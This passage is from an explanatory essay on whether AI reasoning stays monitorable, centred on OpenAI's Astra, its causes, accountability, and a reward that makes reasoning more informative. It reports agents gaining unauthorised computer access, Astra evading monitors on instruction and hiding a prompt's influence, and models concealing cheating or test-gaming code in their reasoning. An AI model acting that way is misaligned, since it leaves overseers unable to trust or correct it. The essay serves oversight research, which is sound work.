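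The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper. It is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that guesses by coin toss scores 0.25.

| What the monitor read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
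|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap for long reasoning |
| Actions and answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

These results come from ordinary conditions, in which nobody gave the model a reason to conceal anything. (OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape its monitors when told to.)

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's, more of them were empty or nearly so, and Astra scored lower on almost every test. On the "Missing evidence" health questions, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. A hospital could therefore recover some of the lost information by paying for higher reasoning effort.

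On another set, "Patient opinion", a change to the prompt, presumably a statement of what the patient thought, shifted Astra's answers. Even when the chain of thought was long, it gave a medical reason that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, so a physician who saw only the final answer would have learned more from Astra on these questions. Young found the reverse pattern in open models, which often mentioned a hint in their reasoning and left it out of the answer.

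The comparison has some weaknesses. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which may follow its own style of reasoning more easily. OpenAI also discounts two results in Astra's favour after reading the transcripts. One came from a test of whether the model had obtained consent before acting, where most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements with the grader about what counted as consent.

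### Critics and OpenAI's reply

The dispute began the day before the release. *The Information* had reported that OpenAI was using a technique that made models reveal less of their thinking, and Marcus (2026), in *Red Alert*, accused the company of being about to cross a safety "redline". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that OpenAI had promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring for Astra, but found the system card "not reassuring on that front". Additional monitoring helps less if the chains of thought have become less informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year chains of thought will very probably be unable to serve their current purpose.

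In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called monitoring a model's visible reasoning fragile. OpenAI followed that paper's recommendation to measure monitorability and publish the results. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice applies the same recommendation through a report to the European Commission's AI Office.

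OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company takes the trend seriously and that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct and Sol received 73. But OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its written reasoning discloses less.

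Tests that don't depend on the chain of thought are better evidence. In one, OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. This helps reviewers, who can more often learn from Astra's answer itself that the model lacked material.

OpenAI also promised not to accept a decline in monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Like OpenAI, AISI has measured a decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the institute tested leading models before release, it found many of the properties that support monitoring weakening, some faster than it had expected.

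### Solving problems without writing

In November, OpenAI researchers published a study of the causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). They examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data, and tracked two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought. The second is controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its reasoning text, such as to write it in lowercase.

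To measure the first, researchers switch off the reasoning and choose tasks that leave no room to work through the problem in the answer, such as those that require a single number. In the courier's case, the model would receive her income and debts and have to output "35" at once, doing the addition and division internally. Researchers can express the result as a time horizon, the length of task a model can manage, measured by how long the task takes a person. OpenAI's system card cites tests by AISI which suggest that the horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold with Astra.

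Wang and colleagues found that models became better at this as the perplexity of the base model fell. A base model is one that has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict ordinary text, but has had no further training. Perplexity measures how well it predicts. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−[log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)] / n)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the probability is one in six, the perplexity is 6. One plausible reason for the link between lower perplexity and less written reasoning is that people leave out steps when they write. To predict the "35" in a sentence saying that payments of €1,005 take up 35% of an income of €2,900, a model has to do the division without seeing it written out. As it gets better at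 predicting such text, it learns to do more of these steps internally.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and urges all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. If it holds, the drop in monitorability is partly a side effect of making models better, and no developer can avoid it simply by leaving the reasoning ungraded.

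Some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover mentions a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through the same layers several times. With four passes, a model does four times as many sequential steps per token, so it can do the same work while writing about a quarter as many tokens.

Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability, a model's ability to shape its reasoning text at will. Controllability matters to a reviewer because text that a model can shape this way is weaker evidence of how it reached its answer. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly as models received more training after pretraining. In Astra, however, it rose during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released Astra, it was still investigating why, but was fairly confident that it had not put significant pressure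 on the reasoning text itself.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out the steps, and one that can write in lowercase on request may never change its reasoning without being asked. They still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Astra fits this prediction, since its scores on both proxies rose and its results on direct tests of monitorability got worse.

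### A short, clean trace

Suppose the bank upgrades its model, and the new chain of thought for the courier's application reads: "Trading history is under 24 months and there is no guarantor. Refuse." This is far easier to read than a trace of 150 sentences, and the officer can confirm both facts in a minute. She loses little from the shorter trace because the written policy settles this case.

The officer loses more when the decision depends on judgment. Suppose another applicant meets every rule, but the policy lets the bank refuse anyone whose payment record causes concern. An older model might have written that one late payment was probably a lapse, then that courier work is unstable, and then that the late payment was therefore worrying. The second step decides the case, and the officer would want to challenge it. A model that can weigh the facts internally may omit that step and still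 write an accurate note: "Late payment 20 months ago, record of concern. Refuse."

A trace that mentions no improper factor should therefore reassure her less as models improve, and an empty trace shouldn't reassure her at all.

She also can't tell from the text whether the case needed only two steps or the model left some out. The provider's count of reasoning tokens doesn't settle this either, because it only measures how much the model wrote. She can still change the applicant's trade and run the file again.

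### Accountability for unreadable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not gain capability at the expense of "scrutability". They begin with summer 2026, when OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They also list incidents involving agents from Anthropic and Google.

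The argument is strong where a legal rule depends on a reason or an intention. A bank discriminates directly if it refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity, but not if it refuses her because of her trading history, though she may receive the same letter in either case. A readable chain of thought could be evidence of which reason applied. OpenAI similarly warns in its system card that a monitor that sees only actions may be unable to distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate misconduct.

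Human reasoning is unreadable too, and people's accounts of it are often wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that it had mattered. Courts still hold people responsible for their decisions. They look at emails, earlier decisions and colleagues' testimony, and question witnesses who can be punished for lying.

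Some of those methods don't work on a model, because penalties don't deter it and its answer to a later question is newly generated text. But a bank that has kept the model and the file can change the applicant's ethnicity and rerun the decision 20 times, whereas a court can't return a loan officer to the day she decided. For a single recommendation, this test makes up for much of what an unreadable trace leaves out.

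It compensates far less when an agent has acted over several days, because nobody can restore every outside system the agent touched. Investigators then depend on records made at the time, and the chain of thought may be the only record that shows what the agent was trying to do. O'Keefe and Winter's concern is therefore more serious for autonomous agents than for models that advise a loan officer.

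EU law also requires the bank to explain a refusal, however little the model writes. If the chain of thought becomes less informative, the bank has to get its evidence from tests, which cost more and have to be thought of by someone first.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning, but one obvious method, letting the reasoning text affect the reward, can backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a result from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google tried this method in a small training run that was not part of any released model, and the share of its cheating that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant.

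Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, a post published on 3 December, propose a reward that needs no monitor and no examples of misconduct. It measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) give the details in a paper of the same name. For each prompt x, the model writes n pairs of a chain of thought z and an output o. The reward for pair i is:

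rᵢ = [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((P(oᵢ | x, z₁) + … + P(oᵢ | x, zₙ)) / n)] / (length of oᵢ)

The first term is high if the output is probable after its own chain of thought. The second term subtracts how probable the same output is, on average, after all the chains of thought for that prompt. Suppose the model writes four chains of thought for a borderline loan file, and the first leads to the one-word output "Refuse".

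| Chains of thought | Probability of "Refuse" after each | Average | Reward for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two argue for refusal, two for approval | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | log(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 |
| All four are vague | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0 |

Averaged over many cases, this estimates the conditional mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output once the prompt is known. The researchers cap the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so training concentrates on the least informative cases. They also penalise the model if a chain of thought starts to lead to different outputs than before. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by using ordinary words with private meanings.

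Anwar and colleagues first damaged models' reasoning and then tried to repair it. In one experiment, they trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which is a common way to cut costs. GPT-5.6 Luna then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4. The score combined how completely the reasoning covered the steps to the output and how easily a person could understand it. The table shows the results after 200 training steps.

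| Questions | Score before | Score after training for brevity | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The repaired model's reasoning was still much shorter than the original's, so the gain didn't come simply from restoring the old length. But the paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of what was lost is too strong for two of these three sets. The score also depends on whether another model rates the reasoning as complete, which is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

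The other experiment with detailed figures is more convincing, because the researchers knew what the model had done. They started with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that often wrote programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and whose reasoning no longer revealed this. A monitor reading the chain of thought caught 1.4 per cent of these failures. After the new training it caught 37.4 per cent, still a minority, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. When training only rewarded longer reasoning, the monitor caught 3.9 per cent of failures. Without the penalty on changed meanings, it caught 54.5 per cent but raised false alarms on 20.1 per cent of the honest programs.

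Bakker and Anwar report that the training also helped models with undamaged reasoning. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses, and the reasoning affected the final answer more often. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explores other methods, including reinforcement learning with a large Qwen model as the judge. Using a judge trains the model to satisfy a particular reader, which is the risk Bakker and Anwar want to avoid.

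Reasoning can predict an output well even when it leaves out the cause. A model that writes "Her debts are too high, so I will refuse" will almost certainly refuse, and that reasoning would earn a good reward even if the applicant's trade was the deciding factor. Anwar and colleagues find that their gains come with more faithful reasoning, but the reward doesn't require faithfulness.

The reward also stays small when the prompt nearly determines the output. The courier's model refused her in 19 of 20 runs. If its output is a single word, the reward for her file can average at most 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a file that the model refuses in half its runs. The method may therefore help least with models like Astra. They can often reach an answer without writing much, so their output depends less on the text that the training is meant to improve.

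A bank would also have to check the retrained model's decisions. Anwar and colleagues describe two ways the training can succeed. In "revelation", the model behaves as before and its reasoning starts to show why. In "replacement", it switches to different reasoning and different behaviour. The reward doesn't favour either, so a model that had been turning down couriers because of their trade might start to include that reason in its written reasoning, or might stop turning them down for it.
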